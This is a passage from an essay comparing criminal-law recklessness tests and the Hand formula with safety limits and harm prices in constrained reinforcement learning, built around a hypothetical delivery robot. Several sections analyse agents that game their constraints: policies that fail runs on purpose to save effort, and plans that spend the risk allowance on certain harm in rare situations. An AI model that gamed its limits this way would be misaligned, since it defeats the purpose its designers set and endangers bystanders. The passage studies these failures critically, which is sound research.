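This faces a difficulty that Jackson and Smith had already anticipated, because a good enough marksman could shoot both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney replies that the single shot is still two choices, because the marksman could have killed either skier alone. But if the only possible shot would kill both or neither, there is just one choice, and its 17.2 percent risk is too high. Whether someone may kill both skiers with one bullet then depends on whether that person could also have shot them separately, which Tarsney admits is very counterintuitive. For a fleet operator, the legality of sending out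 two robots with one command would depend on whether the software could also send each one separately.

Another reply is to set a limit for each person at risk. *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (Aboodi et al., 2008) argues that the threshold view avoids the dilemma if the rule rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to a 9 percent chance of being killed while innocent, but not to the combined risk, because neither skier bears it.

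Huemer objects that such a limit can favour acts that do far more harm, as long as the risk is spread over enough people. With a limit of 10 percent per person, a soldier could not shoot one man who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent non-combatant, but could program a computer to destroy one of ten cities at random. This would kill a million innocent people, yet the limit would allow it because each resident of the ten cities would face a risk of only 10 percent.

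The courier's routes are a milder example. Suppose any road accident would injure the same crossing guard, and the same 50 passengers are always on the bus. A limit of 1 in 2,000 per person per trip rules out the road but allows the bus lane, where the expected number of injuries is five times as high.

Even if the unit were fixed, the number itself would still need to be justified. Tarsney asks why a 27 percent chance of breaking a promise should be entirely acceptable and a 28 percent chance forbidden. He derives a threshold from stochastic dominance, a principle that rules out an option if some alternative is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. If keeping a promise matters more than any pleasure, this principle rules out breaking it whenever the chance that the promise was binding is at least 50 percent.

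The district court in *Hall* used the same 50 percent figure, and it has the same weakness here. A risk only a third as large can be far too great, as the revolver example shows. Tarsney concedes that a judge shouldn't be satisfied with a 49 percent chance that a defendant is innocent, and he offers 50 percent only as the most lenient threshold a strict rule could have.

Huemer's own solution is to give up the threshold. If a harm that is sure to happen counts against an act with some finite weight W, a probability p of that harm counts with weight p × W. If the benefits of two acts each outweigh their risks, the combined benefits then outweigh the combined risks, so the contradiction disappears. But a large enough benefit can then justify any harm. In reinforcement learning, this approach amounts to a fixed penalty, which a later section compares with a limit.

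### Certain harm in a rare branch

A limit on the whole plan has the opposite problem as well, because it can permit something terrible as long as the circumstances that lead to it are rare. Suppose the bus lane is closed and the courier has a joint limit of 1 percent a day. On one morning in 200, a parade fills the footpath. Deliveries to the parade are worth 2,000 points, but the courier can make them only by driving through the crowd, which is certain to injure someone. Compare two plans:

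| | Ordinary days | Parade days | Chance of injury, as seen the night before | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious plan | 10 road trips, 90 by footpath | Stay at the depot | 0.99% | 109.5 |
| Parade plan | 5 road trips, 95 by footpath | Drive through the crowd | 0.997% | 114.5 |

Both plans are within the limit. The parade plan uses about half the risk allowance on the parade, where each unit of risk earns the most reward, so an agent trained under this constraint would prefer that plan.

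Once the parade has started, the 0.997 percent no longer applies. Someone who sees the crowd and still sends the robot out is practically certain that it will hurt somebody, so under the Code that person acts knowingly. It would be no defence that a parade had only a 1 in 200 chance of happening.

The case is harder if the operator approved the plan months ago and doesn't check each morning. When approving it, the operator knew there was a 0.5 percent chance each day that the robot would drive into a crowd. A court following *Hall* would probably reject "running a delivery service" as a description of that conduct, because the phrase leaves out the instruction that made the plan dangerous.

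Limits on expected harm have the same defect, as in the earlier example of the courier that draws lots each morning. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, call it "stochastic self-destruction". Their example is a rover choosing between two tunnels. Tunnel A has a 50 percent chance of being rocky, and driving over rocks does 10 units of damage to the wheels. The limit on expected damage is 5. The rover has a sensor that is right 80 percent of the time. If the sensor indicates rocks, the expected damage in tunnel A rises to 8, and if it indicates a clear path, the expected damage falls to 2. The average is (8 + 2)/2 = 5, which meets the limit, so the best plan is to enter tunnel A whatever the sensor indicates. Half the time, the rover goes ahead with an expected damage of 8, although it has a permissible alternative.

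Like Gan and Mandal, Ho and colleagues would reapply a limit at every later point, but their limit also counts the expected damage so far. In a simplified version of the example, this lowers the rover's expected reward from 12 to 10. For the courier, a similar rule would require that, given everything observed so far, the chance of an injury during the rest of the day be at most 1 percent. This rule excludes the parade plan.

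*Long-Term Sequential Decision Making under Risk* (2026) calls criteria "resolute" if they assess the total outcome once, from the start. The law isn't resolute in this sense, so a limit that applies afresh after every observation is closer to the legal test. However, such a limit can be very restrictive.

*Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) gives a small example in which an agent's safety score must average at least one half. One action leads with equal probability to a state where the agent can score 1 for both safety and reward, or to a state where it scores 0 for both. The other action always scores 1 for safety and 0 for reward. If the requirement applies only to the average expected at the start, the first action just meets it and earns an average reward of one half. If every later state must also meet the requirement, the state that scores 0 fails, so the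 agent must choose the second action and earns no reward.

Sometimes no plan can avoid a bad state entirely. If the courier's brakes fail on a hill, every available action may carry more than a 1 percent risk of injuring someone, and then a 1 percent limit that applies in every situation can't be met. A court would ask whether the chosen action was justified given the alternatives, and would not find the operator reckless merely because every option was dangerous.

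## What makes a risk justified, and what a constrained agent asks instead

A surgeon can take a far greater risk than Nathan Hall took on the ski slope without being reckless. In its ruling on Hall's case, the Colorado Supreme Court gave the example of an operation that has a 75 percent chance of killing a patient who will certainly die without it. The risk is substantial, but the operation's purpose justifies it.

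### What jurors weigh

Jurors decide whether a risk is unjustifiable by weighing the nature and purpose of the conduct against the danger it creates. Robinson (2003), in *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*, gives the example of dynamiting, which may be justified to build a hospital but not to entertain an explosives club.

Johnson (2008), in *Mens Rea for Sexual Abuse*, writes the comparison as a formula. If P is the probability of the harm, G its gravity and U the social value of the conduct, the risk is unjustifiable when

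P × G > U

Johnson adapts this formula from the test Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 for civil negligence, which compares expected harm with the cost of preventing it. The Model Penal Code contains no such formula, but Johnson argues that its wording implies one, because a risk can only be "justified" by something weighed against it, and the Code tells jurors to consider the purpose of the conduct.

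The surgeon's case shows that the formula needs a baseline, because jurors have to compare the operation with what would happen without it. The patient would certainly die without surgery, so operating lowers the expected number of deaths from 1 to 0.75. If jurors only weighed the 0.75 expected deaths against the 25 percent chance of survival, the operation would seem unjustified.

Under the legal test, whether a risk is justified depends on the circumstances the person knew about, but not on the person's own values. According to Simons's *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?* (2003), the Code's commentary fairly clearly requires the person to be aware that the risk is substantial, but not that it is unjustifiable. An operator's sincere belief that hot lunches are worth an occasional broken leg is therefore no defence.

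The circumstances can include the person's job. In *People v. Cooper* (2026), the Colorado Court of Appeals considered the case of Jeremy Cooper, a paramedic who injected Elijah McClain with ketamine while police were restraining him. McClain died, and a jury convicted Cooper of criminally negligent homicide. The trial judge had told the jurors to apply the standard of "a reasonable person" and, when they asked for a definition of the standard of care, to give the words their ordinary meaning. The appeal judges reversed the conviction in June 2026 and ordered a new trial, because the jurors should have compared Cooper with a reasonable paramedic treating someone in McClain's condition. The case was about negligence, but the Code's definition of recklessness also refers to the actor's situation. On the same reasoning, jurors would compare the courier's operator with a careful operator of delivery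 robots.

Disregarding an unjustified risk is criminal only if it is also a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. The Colorado Supreme Court contrasts this with the lesser deviation that makes someone liable for damages in a civil case. Someone who slightly misjudges how much risk is justified therefore has some leeway. A chance constraint allows no such leeway, since a policy with a 1.01 percent risk breaks a 1 percent limit just as a policy with a 50 percent risk does.

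### Separate tests or one balance

The Code requires a risk to be "substantial and unjustifiable", and Simons points out that this can mean two things.

On one reading, the two words set separate tests. A risk is substantial if its probability is above a fixed threshold, for which Simons uses 5 percent as an illustration, whatever the harm and whatever the reason for taking it. Only then do jurors ask whether it was justified. With t as the threshold, a risk can be reckless only if

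P > t and P × G > U

On the other reading, the worse the reason, the smaller the risk needs to be. Simons gives the example of someone who fires a gun into the air to frighten another person. The chance of killing anyone may be tiny, but there is no good reason to take it. If "substantial" depends entirely on the balance between risk and reason, the threshold disappears and only one condition is left:

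P × G > U

Simons finds that the Code's commentary supports both readings. It repeatedly refers to awareness of a substantial risk, which suggests a separate requirement. But a footnote says that smaller risks might be enough "if there is no pretense of any justification" for taking them. The Colorado ruling in *Hall* falls between the two readings, because it keeps the tests separate but considers the severity of the harm when deciding whether a risk is substantial.

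The legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan defend the single balance in *The Essence of Culpability* (2009), a chapter of their book on criminal law. They base both sides of the balance on the person's own estimates and multiply the benefit by the chance of achieving it. A model criminal code from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) also has no threshold. It defines recklessness as taking a risk that is objectively unjustifiable in the circumstances known to the person.

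A chance constraint forbids a policy when P exceeds the risk allowance δ. The table compares this rule with the two legal readings, setting both t and δ at 1 percent. It counts an injury as 100 units of harm and measures benefit on the same scale. "Reckless" assumes the person knows the risk and the deviation is gross.

| Act | Chance of injury | Expected harm | Benefit | Separate tests | One balance | Chance constraint |
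|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing for a small thrill, quiet street | 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.1 | not reckless | reckless | allowed |
| Delivering medicine | 0.5% | 0.5 | 5 | not reckless | not reckless | allowed |
| Racing for a small thrill, busy street | 5% | 5 | 0.1 | reckless | reckless | forbidden |
| Delivering urgent blood | 5% | 5 | 20 | not reckless | not reckless | forbidden |

If the law tests the size of a risk and its justification separately, it permits everything that the chance constraint permits, as well as larger risks taken for a good enough reason. If the law weighs the two against each other, the law and the constraint each permit some risks that the other forbids. The constraint permits the race on the quiet street, which the law forbids because there is no adequate reason for it. The constraint also forbids the blood delivery, which the law permits because the reason for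 it is very good.

Simons (2010) raises two difficulties with the single balance in *Retributivism Refined*, a review of Alexander and Ferzan's book. He imagines a man who strolls through a crowd only because he hopes somebody will bump into him and get hurt. The risk is minute but has no acceptable purpose, so the rule would make the stroll a crime. Simons also doubts that a ratio of benefit to harm is enough. For a driver speeding to hospital, knowingly killing one pedestrian to save five passengers seems worse than taking a 20 percent chance of killing one pedestrian to save one passenger, although the ratio is five to one in both cases.

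### Below the limit, no reason is needed

Suppose the bus lane is closed, the courier has 100 lunches to deliver, and the chance of an accident during the day must be at most 1 percent. The best policy is again to make ten trips by road and 90 by footpath. Together, the ten road trips carry a 0.996 percent chance of injuring someone. Each road trip earns one extra point because the lunch arrives slightly sooner.

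The constraint does not require those ten points to be worth the risk. If the road earned only a hundredth of a point more than the footpath, the courier would still make ten road trips. The same is true of limits on expected harm and on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average harm in the worst cases. If both options earn the same reward, the agent may even take the riskier one, as the robots in Moghimi and Ávila Pires's velocity tasks did when they used up their allowance without earning more.

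Whether the law is stricter depends on whether it applies separate tests or a single balance. If the tests are separate and the threshold is above 0.996 percent, nobody has to justify the ten trips. If there is a single balance, the operator needs a reason, though a slight one may be enough for small risks. Simons discusses a woman who drives carefully but gets almost no enjoyment from it. Even careful driving endangers others, but Simons thinks her trip is justifiable if other road users wouldn't object. Pedestrians might accept the courier's road trips on similar grounds, especially if they order lunches themselves, but they are less likely to accept risks that benefit nobody.

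### Agents that fail on purpose

An agent can also have an incentive to cause the event that the constraint is meant to make rare. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must complete a task safely with a given probability while using as little of a resource, such as fuel or battery power, as possible. The paper calls this use "cost", but "effort" avoids confusion with harm. Failed runs often take less effort than successful ones, so the best policy under a standard joint chance constraint can include the planned failures mentioned earlier.

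Their smallest example has one decision and two actions:

- Giving up takes no effort and always fails.
- Trying takes one unit of effort and succeeds half the time.

The agent must succeed at least 25 percent of the time. If it tried every time, it would succeed in 50 percent of runs, using one unit of effort per run. Under the standard formulation, however, the only solution is for the agent to toss a coin and give up half the time. This lowers its success rate to exactly 25 percent and its average effort to 0.5 units. A successful run still takes one unit of effort, so the extra failures don't improve the successful runs.

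Schmid and colleagues then simulated a delivery robot in four environments with different obstacles. Random disturbances affected its movement and steering. It had 15 steps to reach a target, and its effort was the sum of its speeds. A run failed if the robot hit an obstacle or didn't arrive in time, and at least 60 percent of runs had to succeed.

They compared the standard formulation with a new one that ignores the effort spent on failed runs. They computed policies for both by dynamic programming (DP), which works backwards from the last step, and also trained policies for the new one by reinforcement learning (RL). The table shows the average effort over 1,000 simulated runs of each policy.

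| Environment | Formulation | All runs | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Standard, DP | 9.84 | 0.96 | 16.38 |
| Simple | New, DP | 12.53 | 6.85 | 16.23 |
| Simple | New, RL | 12.49 | 7.77 | 15.30 |
| Simple-Slit | Standard, DP | 9.46 | 0.68 | 16.23 |
| Simple-Slit | New, DP | 11.39 | 6.75 | 14.31 |
| Simple-Slit | New, RL | 14.62 | 11.67 | 16.30 |
| Zigzag | Standard, DP | 8.47 | 0.72 | 13.30 |
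| Zigzag | New, DP | 10.16 | 6.83 | 12.63 |
| Zigzag | New, RL | 12.15 | 8.26 | 14.45 |
| Balls | Standard, DP | 5.85 | 0.73 | 9.21 |
| Balls | New, DP | 5.93 | 4.10 | 7.04 |
| Balls | New, RL | 7.93 | 5.28 | 9.31 |

Under the standard formulation, failed runs took less than one unit of effort because the robot mostly stayed near its starting point. Judging from the averages, it failed on roughly 40 percent of runs in every environment, about as often as the limit allowed. When it did set out, it took a long, cautious route. Changing the required success rate changed how often the robot stayed near the start but not the effort a successful delivery took, so the permitted risk did not make deliveries more efficient.

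With the new formulation, the robot failed about as often, but it failed while trying to reach the target by a shorter and riskier route. Among the policies computed by DP, the new formulation reduced the effort of a successful run by 1 percent in the Simple environment and 24 percent in Balls.

For a courier robot, the standard policy might well be less dangerous to bystanders than the new behaviour. A robot that stays near its starting point fails to deliver its parcel but is unlikely to hurt anyone, whereas one that takes a risky short cut may hit something. Schmid and colleagues put both kinds of failure under the same limit, while a jury considering recklessness towards injury would consider only the collisions.

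Deliberate failure is much worse when failing means a crash. Suppose a crash ended the courier's working day, and the designer set a quota of deliveries to attempt but rewarded the agent only for saving battery power. Crashing on the first trip would then save the most power, and a 1 percent limit would let the agent crash deliberately on one day in 100. As in the parade example, a person who chose to crash on a given day would be acting knowingly, however rarely the policy selected that action.

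### Counting only the successful runs

The obvious remedy is to add up effort over successful runs only. But the agent could then improve its score by turning an expensive success into a failure, because the effort would no longer count. Schmid and colleagues therefore let the optimiser choose a weight a between 0 and 1 for each possible run:

minimise E[a × effort], subject to E[a × S] ≥ α

S is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and α is the required probability of success. A failed run contributes nothing towards α, so the optimiser gives it a weight of 0, and its low effort no longer helps. The optimiser can also give a weight of 0 to a successful run that took a lot of effort. That run then counts towards neither the effort nor the required successes, so there is no benefit in making it fail.

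To compute the policy, they adapt the flag-and-multiplier method from Schmid's 2023 paper by also adding the effort so far to the state. The multiplier λ is again the reward for a successful run. In an environment with a short route through a narrow gap and a longer way round, accepting more risk now shortened the successful runs. With λ at 14, the robot went through the gap and succeeded on 46 percent of runs, with an average effort of 12.41 when it succeeded. With λ at 20, it went round and succeeded on 96 percent, with an average effort of 16.99.

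The method has several limitations:

- **Ties.** Policies with different success rates can be equally good. In the two-action example, trying every time ties with tossing a coin. A second optimisation can pick the safest of the tied policies, and the researchers found no measurable ties in longer tasks.
- **Computation.** DP divides the robot's surroundings into a grid, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The grid also introduces an error, so the real success rate can be lower than the calculated one. The paper gives a bound on the shortfall.
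- **Learning.** RL avoids the grid but took between 91 and 132 minutes per environment, whereas DP took under two minutes for each value of λ. Successful runs also took more effort with RL than with DP in three of the four environments. In Simple-Slit, the RL policy never learned to use the gap.
- **Evidence.** All the experiments are simulations of a robot moving in two dimensions.

The remedy removes the incentive to fail, but the agent still doesn't need a good reason to take a risk. A robot that saves a little battery power by passing close to pedestrians still satisfies the constraint if it hits them rarely enough. Jurors applying the recklessness test would ask whether the saving justified the danger.

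### Above the limit, no reason is enough

On another day, the courier has 40 urgent blood deliveries to make. Blood that goes by footpath arrives too late to use. The road is as dangerous as before, so sending all 40 by road carries a 3.9 percent chance of at least one accident. The 1 percent limit allows only ten of these trips, so the courier refuses the other 30.

If one in 20 of these deliveries saves a life, refusing 30 of them leads, on average, to 1.5 more deaths and 0.03 fewer injuries. The agent refuses them whether the designer rewards each delivery with two points or two million. A jury would be very unlikely to find an operator reckless for sending all 40, on either reading of the Code, because although the risk may be substantial, the reason for taking it is about as strong as the surgeon's.

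The agent does consider benefit when deciding how to use its allowance. On a day with five blood deliveries and 95 lunches, it sends all the blood by road first. That leaves five road trips, so it also sends five lunches by road, for one extra point each. It ranks risks by the points they gain, but doesn't assess whether the last risk it takes is worth taking or whether the first one it refuses would have been.

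A longer accounting period can help. Suppose the operator replaces the daily limit with a limit of 0.1 expected injuries over ten days, which allows 100 road trips. If nine of those days are lunch days and one is the blood day, a courier that knows the schedule can send all 40 units of blood by road and have 60 road trips left for lunches. Making ten road trips every day would cause the same expected harm but leave 30 blood deliveries undone. However, a long emergency could still use up the allowance, and the courier would still not have to justify the risk of the 60 lunch trips.

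The designer could also count deaths from a lack of blood as harm, so that refusing a delivery would no longer look safe. But then no policy would keep the chance of harm within the 1 percent limit, since even sending all 40 by road carries a 3.9 percent risk of an accident. A robot surgeon would have the same problem with the patient in the Colorado ruling, whose chance of dying is 75 percent with the operation and 100 percent without it. If only deaths caused by surgery counted as harm, a 1 percent limit would require the robot to let the patient die.

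### The case for a limit without exceptions

A rigid limit protects people when the agent is wrong about the benefit. Suppose the operator lets the courier exceed the limit for urgent blood, which the courier identifies from the order description. On an ordinary day of 100 lunches, a courier that mislabels one lunch in 20 sends five by road under the exception. If customers discover that writing "blood" speeds up delivery, it might send all 100 by road, with a 9.5 percent chance of an accident. Under the rigid limit, it makes at most ten road trips, however badly it misjudges what it is carrying.

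Johnson makes a similar argument about people. Under a recklessness standard in prosecutions for child sexual abuse, jurors would have to decide how much risk of a partner being under age a reasonable person would accept. Johnson argues that jurors are badly placed to decide this, and that evidence about the victim's sexual history distorts their judgement. Johnson concludes that the legislature should set a low threshold in advance, such as "a realistic possibility", so that jurors decide only whether the risk exceeded it. Many state laws on drunk-driving homicide already weigh risk and benefit in advance. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the driver was reckless about causing a death, because lawmakers have decided that driving drunk is too dangerous to justify.

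These are arguments only against letting a biased judge weigh the benefit. Lawmakers would still set Johnson's threshold by comparing the gravity of the harm with the value of the conduct. They would do it once, for a single offence, whereas the value of the courier's deliveries varies, since it carries lunches on one day and blood on another. The Code doesn't let people approve their own risks either, since a defendant's belief that a risk was worth taking is no defence. An operator could follow the same principle by having hospitals, rather than the courier or its customers, certify which deliveries are urgent.

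A rigid limit also doesn't protect anyone from errors in estimating the risk. If the road's accident rate is actually 1 in 100 per trip, the ten permitted trips carry a 9.6 percent chance of an accident instead of 1 percent. An agent that overstates benefits when exceptions depend on them might also understate risks when a limit depends on them.

A second argument for a fixed limit is that reward isn't the same as social value. The courier's points might only reflect what customers pay. An exception for high-reward deliveries would then let rich customers pay to endanger pedestrians, and jurors would be unlikely to accept a large fee as a justification. A fixed limit at least stops customers from buying more risk than the designer allowed.

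But the same reward determines who benefits from the risk below the limit. If delivering an executive's lunch by road earns five extra points and delivering a unit of blood by road earns three, the courier uses the ten road trips for lunches first. The rigid limit reduces the damage from a bad reward function but doesn't correct the function. The designer could record social benefit as a separate number, as constrained reinforcement learning does with harm, and use it to decide which deliveries deserve an exception.

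The number would be hard to choose. Alexander and Ferzan suggest that jurors sort a person's reasons into five classes: evil, antisocial, trivial, decent, and weighty enough to justify or excuse the act. They admit they can't list every reason in each class. Simons expects a full list to become about as complicated as existing criminal codes, and complains that their sample jury instruction gives no guidance on which reasons justify a risk. A designer would face the same difficulty, and would have to resolve it before the agent started work.

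Finally, people can know a fixed limit in advance and check whether an agent has met it. Robinson criticises the Code because its definition of recklessness helps jurors decide whether to blame someone afterwards but gives people no usable rule about which risks to avoid. A verdict doesn't supply one either, because a jury may acquit on the ground that the defendant's disregard of the risk wasn't a gross deviation, and the public may wrongly conclude that the risk was acceptable. The jurors in Cooper's trial had to ask what standard to apply. To check whether the courier has met its limit, an auditor needs only the limit, the accident records and enough data.

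Robinson, however, accepts that the law can't describe every prohibited risk precisely. Instead of a number, he wants criminal codes to set out which factors matter, including the benefit of the conduct, and how they relate. An audit that leaves out benefit can also miss what matters most. For example, the simulated robot that stayed near its starting point on about 40 percent of runs would pass a check of its 60 percent success rate.

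An exception can be auditable too. The operator could publish a rule that allows up to 40 road trips a day to deliver blood that a hospital has certified as urgent, and an auditor could compare the trips with the hospital's orders. Pedestrians would know the rule in advance, and the courier couldn't extend it to lunch deliveries. But the operator would have to foresee which emergencies deserve an exception, whereas jurors decide after hearing what the emergency was.

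## Putting a price on harm, and designs that combine a price with a limit

A designer who wants the agent to have a reason for every risk can go back to a fixed penalty. If the multiplier λ never changes, the agent maximises E[R] − λE[C], so it prefers a riskier plan to a safer one only when

added reward > λ × added expected harm

This is a weighing test, and λ is the price of harm. Suppose the price is 5,000 points per injury. A road trip causes an expected 0.001 injuries, so the courier loses 5 points for the trip. Delivering lunch by road gains one extra point, so the courier takes the footpath. If delivering blood by road gains 50 extra points, the courier takes the road. Under this test every risk counts, however small, and a large enough benefit can outweigh any risk.

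### The Hand formula

American lawyers know this comparison from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a federal appeal about a sunken barge. In January 1944, six barges moored off a Manhattan pier broke loose after a tug's crew adjusted their lines. One, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller punctured its hull. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, the man in charge of it, had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges broke loose.

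Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. He wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability P that the barge will break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if

B < P × L

For the courier, the precaution is to take the footpath, and its burden, B, is the reward lost by doing so. For a delivery of lunches, B is 1 and P × L is 0.001 × 5,000 = 5, so using the road is negligent. For a delivery of blood, B is 50, which is more than 5, so using the road is not negligent. The fixed multiplier gives the same answers.

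Hand put no figures into the formula. He held only that, in a busy wartime harbour, the barge's owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours unless the bargee had an excuse for being absent. The owner therefore bore a third of the loss from the sinking. *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the 'Hand Formula'* argues that even the judges who support the formula, Richard Posner and Frank Easterbrook, have never managed to use it to decide whether someone was negligent. An agent with a fixed multiplier applies it to every choice, so the designer has to supply numbers that courts have not had to specify.

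Carroll Towing also concerned negligence in tort, the civil law of compensation. Recklessness under the Model Penal Code requires awareness of the risk and a gross deviation from law-abiding conduct. One way to write the gross deviation is as a margin m greater than 1:

P × L > m × B

If m is 10, taking a lunch by road is negligent but not a gross deviation, because the expected harm is five times the benefit. Taking it by bus lane is a gross deviation, because the expected harm is 25 times the benefit. The Code gives no value for m, and jurors may not think in ratios.

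The margin gives people leeway when a jury judges them afterwards, but building it into training would be a mistake. Dividing the price by ten would reduce it to 500 points per injury, and the courier would take all 100 lunches by road.

### How a limit changes the price

Under a fixed limit, the price of harm is the value gained from the last unit of permitted harm, so it changes with the day's work. The table shows this for a limit of 0.01 expected injuries a day, which allows ten road trips.

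| Day's deliveries | Sent by road | Gain from one more road trip | Implied price per injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 lunches | 8 lunches | none | 0 |
| 100 lunches | 10 lunches | 1 point | 1,000 |
| 5 blood, 95 lunches | 5 blood, 5 lunches | 1 point | 1,000 |
| 40 blood, 60 lunches | 10 blood | 50 points | 50,000 |

On the last of these days, the courier gives up 50 points to avoid a risk that it takes for one point on an ordinary day, even though having more blood to deliver doesn't make the pedestrians more valuable.

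With a fixed price, the amount of harm varies instead. At 5,000 points per injury, the courier makes no road trips on a day of lunches and 100 on a day of blood deliveries. Those 100 trips carry a 9.5 percent chance of at least one accident. If the road is closed, the courier takes the blood by bus lane, because the charge of 25 points per trip is still less than the gain of 50. The expected number of injuries that day is then 0.5.

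### When a price works better than a limit

Economists have studied the same choice for pollution, which a government can control by taxing emissions or by capping them. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), shows that the two are equivalent if the regulator knows all the costs and benefits. They differ when the regulator has to choose before knowing the costs. To a close approximation, the advantage of a price over a quantity is then

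Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

In the courier's case, the quantity is safety, and its cost is the reward given up. C″ is how fast the cost of an extra unit of safety rises, and B″, which is negative, is how fast the benefit of an extra unit changes. The variance σ² describes how unsure the designer is about the cost, for instance because nobody knows whether the courier will be carrying lunches or blood that day. A price is better when C″ is larger than the size of B″. The designer's uncertainty about the benefit of safety doesn't affect the comparison if it is unrelated to the uncertainty about cost.

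The benefit side often favours a price. If ten injuries are about ten times as bad as one, each injury avoided is worth about the same and B″ is close to zero. The designer can then charge that amount per injury and let the agent work out how many risks are worth taking. A limit is better where harm becomes much worse past some level. Weitzman's example is the level of pollution at which a river becomes unfit for swimming. For the courier, it might be the number of casualties that fills the local emergency ward.

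The cost side is less favourable. Going by road gains one point for every lunch, so the cost of safety is constant at 1,000 points per injury avoided. As in the Lagrangian example, the courier makes 100 road trips if the price is below 1,000 points and none if it is above. Weitzman warns that where costs are nearly flat, the smallest miscalculation leads to far too much or far too little being produced. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* similarly finds that small errors in applying the Hand formula substantially distort how much care people take.

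A price gives finer control if some deliveries gain more than others from going by road. Suppose the gain per lunch ranges evenly from 0 to 2 points. Then 50 lunches go by road at a price of 1,000, and 40 go by road at a price of 1,200.

How much a mistake matters depends on its direction. Suppose an injury really is as bad as losing 5,000 points, and one day in 100 has 100 blood deliveries while each of the other days has 100 lunch deliveries. The table shows the net gain over always taking the footpath, after subtracting 5,000 points per expected injury.

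| Rule | Lunch day | Blood day | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 5,000 | 0 | 4,500 | 45 |
| Price of 900 | −400 | 4,500 | −351 |
| Price of 60,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit of ten road trips | −40 | 450 | −35.1 |

The correct price gives the best result. A price that is too low leads to ten times as much damage as the limit does. A price that is too high loses only the benefit of fast blood deliveries, although that may include saving lives. Weitzman concludes that prices can be a disastrous choice far more often than quantities, so he expects cautious planners often to prefer quantities.

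The case for a price is stronger when there are many independent producers. If each of 100 robots may make ten road trips, one robot might use all ten to deliver lunches while another that has run out of trips has to take urgent blood by footpath. Charging every robot the same price for risk shifts the risk to the robots whose deliveries benefit most from taking it. A single limit for the whole fleet can do the same, but only if the robots share information about what they are carrying.

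Robert Cooter applied a similar distinction to law in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), which the magazine *Regulation* summarised in *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985). A price is what someone pays for doing something permitted, and a sanction is a penalty for doing something forbidden. Under a price, the cost of an activity rises gradually, whereas a sanction makes the cost jump at the line between permitted and forbidden conduct. People therefore respond to the size of a price, but under a sanction they respond mostly to where the line is. Cooter recommends a sanction if officials know the right level of conduct but can't measure the harm in each case, and a price if they can measure the harm but don't know the right level.

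In Cooter's scheme, liability for negligence is a sanction, even though Hand's formula uses a price to set the standard of care. Sanctions also usually depend on the person's state of mind, as the penalty for recklessness does, whereas prices depend only on the harm. The courier loses 5,000 points per injury whether or not it could have predicted the accident.

### A minimum or maximum price

Weitzman compares a single price with a single quantity because both are simple and familiar, and acknowledges that other instruments are possible. The Lagrangian method makes it easy to combine a price with a quantity limit in a constrained agent. Its multiplier can normally take any value from zero upwards, and a designer can narrow that range in two ways.

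With a **minimum price**, the multiplier never falls below a set value, such as 5,000 points per injury. The agent can take a risk only if the benefit is worth at least that much, and it must also stay within the limit. With a **maximum price**, the multiplier never rises above 5,000. The agent can freely cause harm up to the limit, and can exceed the limit for any benefit worth more than 5,000 points per injury. The table gives the number of road trips under each rule.

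| Rule | 100 lunches | 40 blood, 60 lunches | 100 blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 0.01 injuries | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fixed price of 5,000 | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Limit of 0.05 injuries, minimum price of 5,000 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| Limit of 0.01 injuries, maximum price of 5,000 | 10 | 40 | 100 |

The maximum price is closest to the reading that treats "substantial" and "unjustifiable" as two separate tests, because only a larger risk needs a good enough reason. The fixed price matches the reading on which jurors weigh risk against benefit. The minimum price is stricter than both, because a risk has to be small and also worth taking. If the price matches the value jurors would put on an injury, the minimum price permits nothing that either reading forbids. But on the last day it sends half the blood by footpath, even though the road would gain 50 points per delivery for a charge of 5.

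That strictness is useful when the agent may be wrong about the benefit. If customers label all 100 lunches as blood, a courier with a maximum price sends all of them by road, while one with a minimum price stops at 50. Because the minimum price already discourages trivial risks, the designer can set a higher limit than would be sensible without it. With a limit of 0.05 and no minimum price, the courier would take 50 lunches by road on an ordinary day.

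### Choosing the safest of nearly equal plans

Another design does not require the designer to set a price on harm. The designer first finds the highest reward available within the limit, then picks the least harmful plan whose reward is no more than a small amount ε below it. If ε is zero, the second step only chooses among plans that tie for the highest reward, as in the second optimisation that Schmid and colleagues suggest. Even then, the courier whose limit is 0.5 injuries a day would choose the road over the bus lane, because the two earn the same reward and the road causes less harm.

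Suppose the limit allows ten road trips and ε is 5 points. On a day with five blood deliveries and 95 lunches, the best plan sends the blood and five lunches by road. The safest plan within 5 points of it sends only the blood by road. On a day with 40 blood deliveries, the best plan uses all ten road trips for blood. Giving up any of those trips would lose 50 points, so the plan stays the same.

However, the rule doesn't compare the reward given up with the harm avoided. On a day of 100 lunches, it cuts the road trips from ten to five and then stops, although cutting a sixth trip would avoid just as much harm and lose the same one point of reward. Doubling every reward without changing ε would also make the agent less careful.

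### A planner for self-driving cars

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, combined a limit with a price in software that plans a car's movements. Geisslinger and colleagues published the final version in February 2023. The software doesn't learn a policy by trial and error. At each time step, it does the following:

1. It generates many possible paths for the car and estimates the risk that each path poses to each road user.
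2. It sorts the paths into four levels, which are physically impossible, leading to a collision, above the maximum acceptable risk, and valid.
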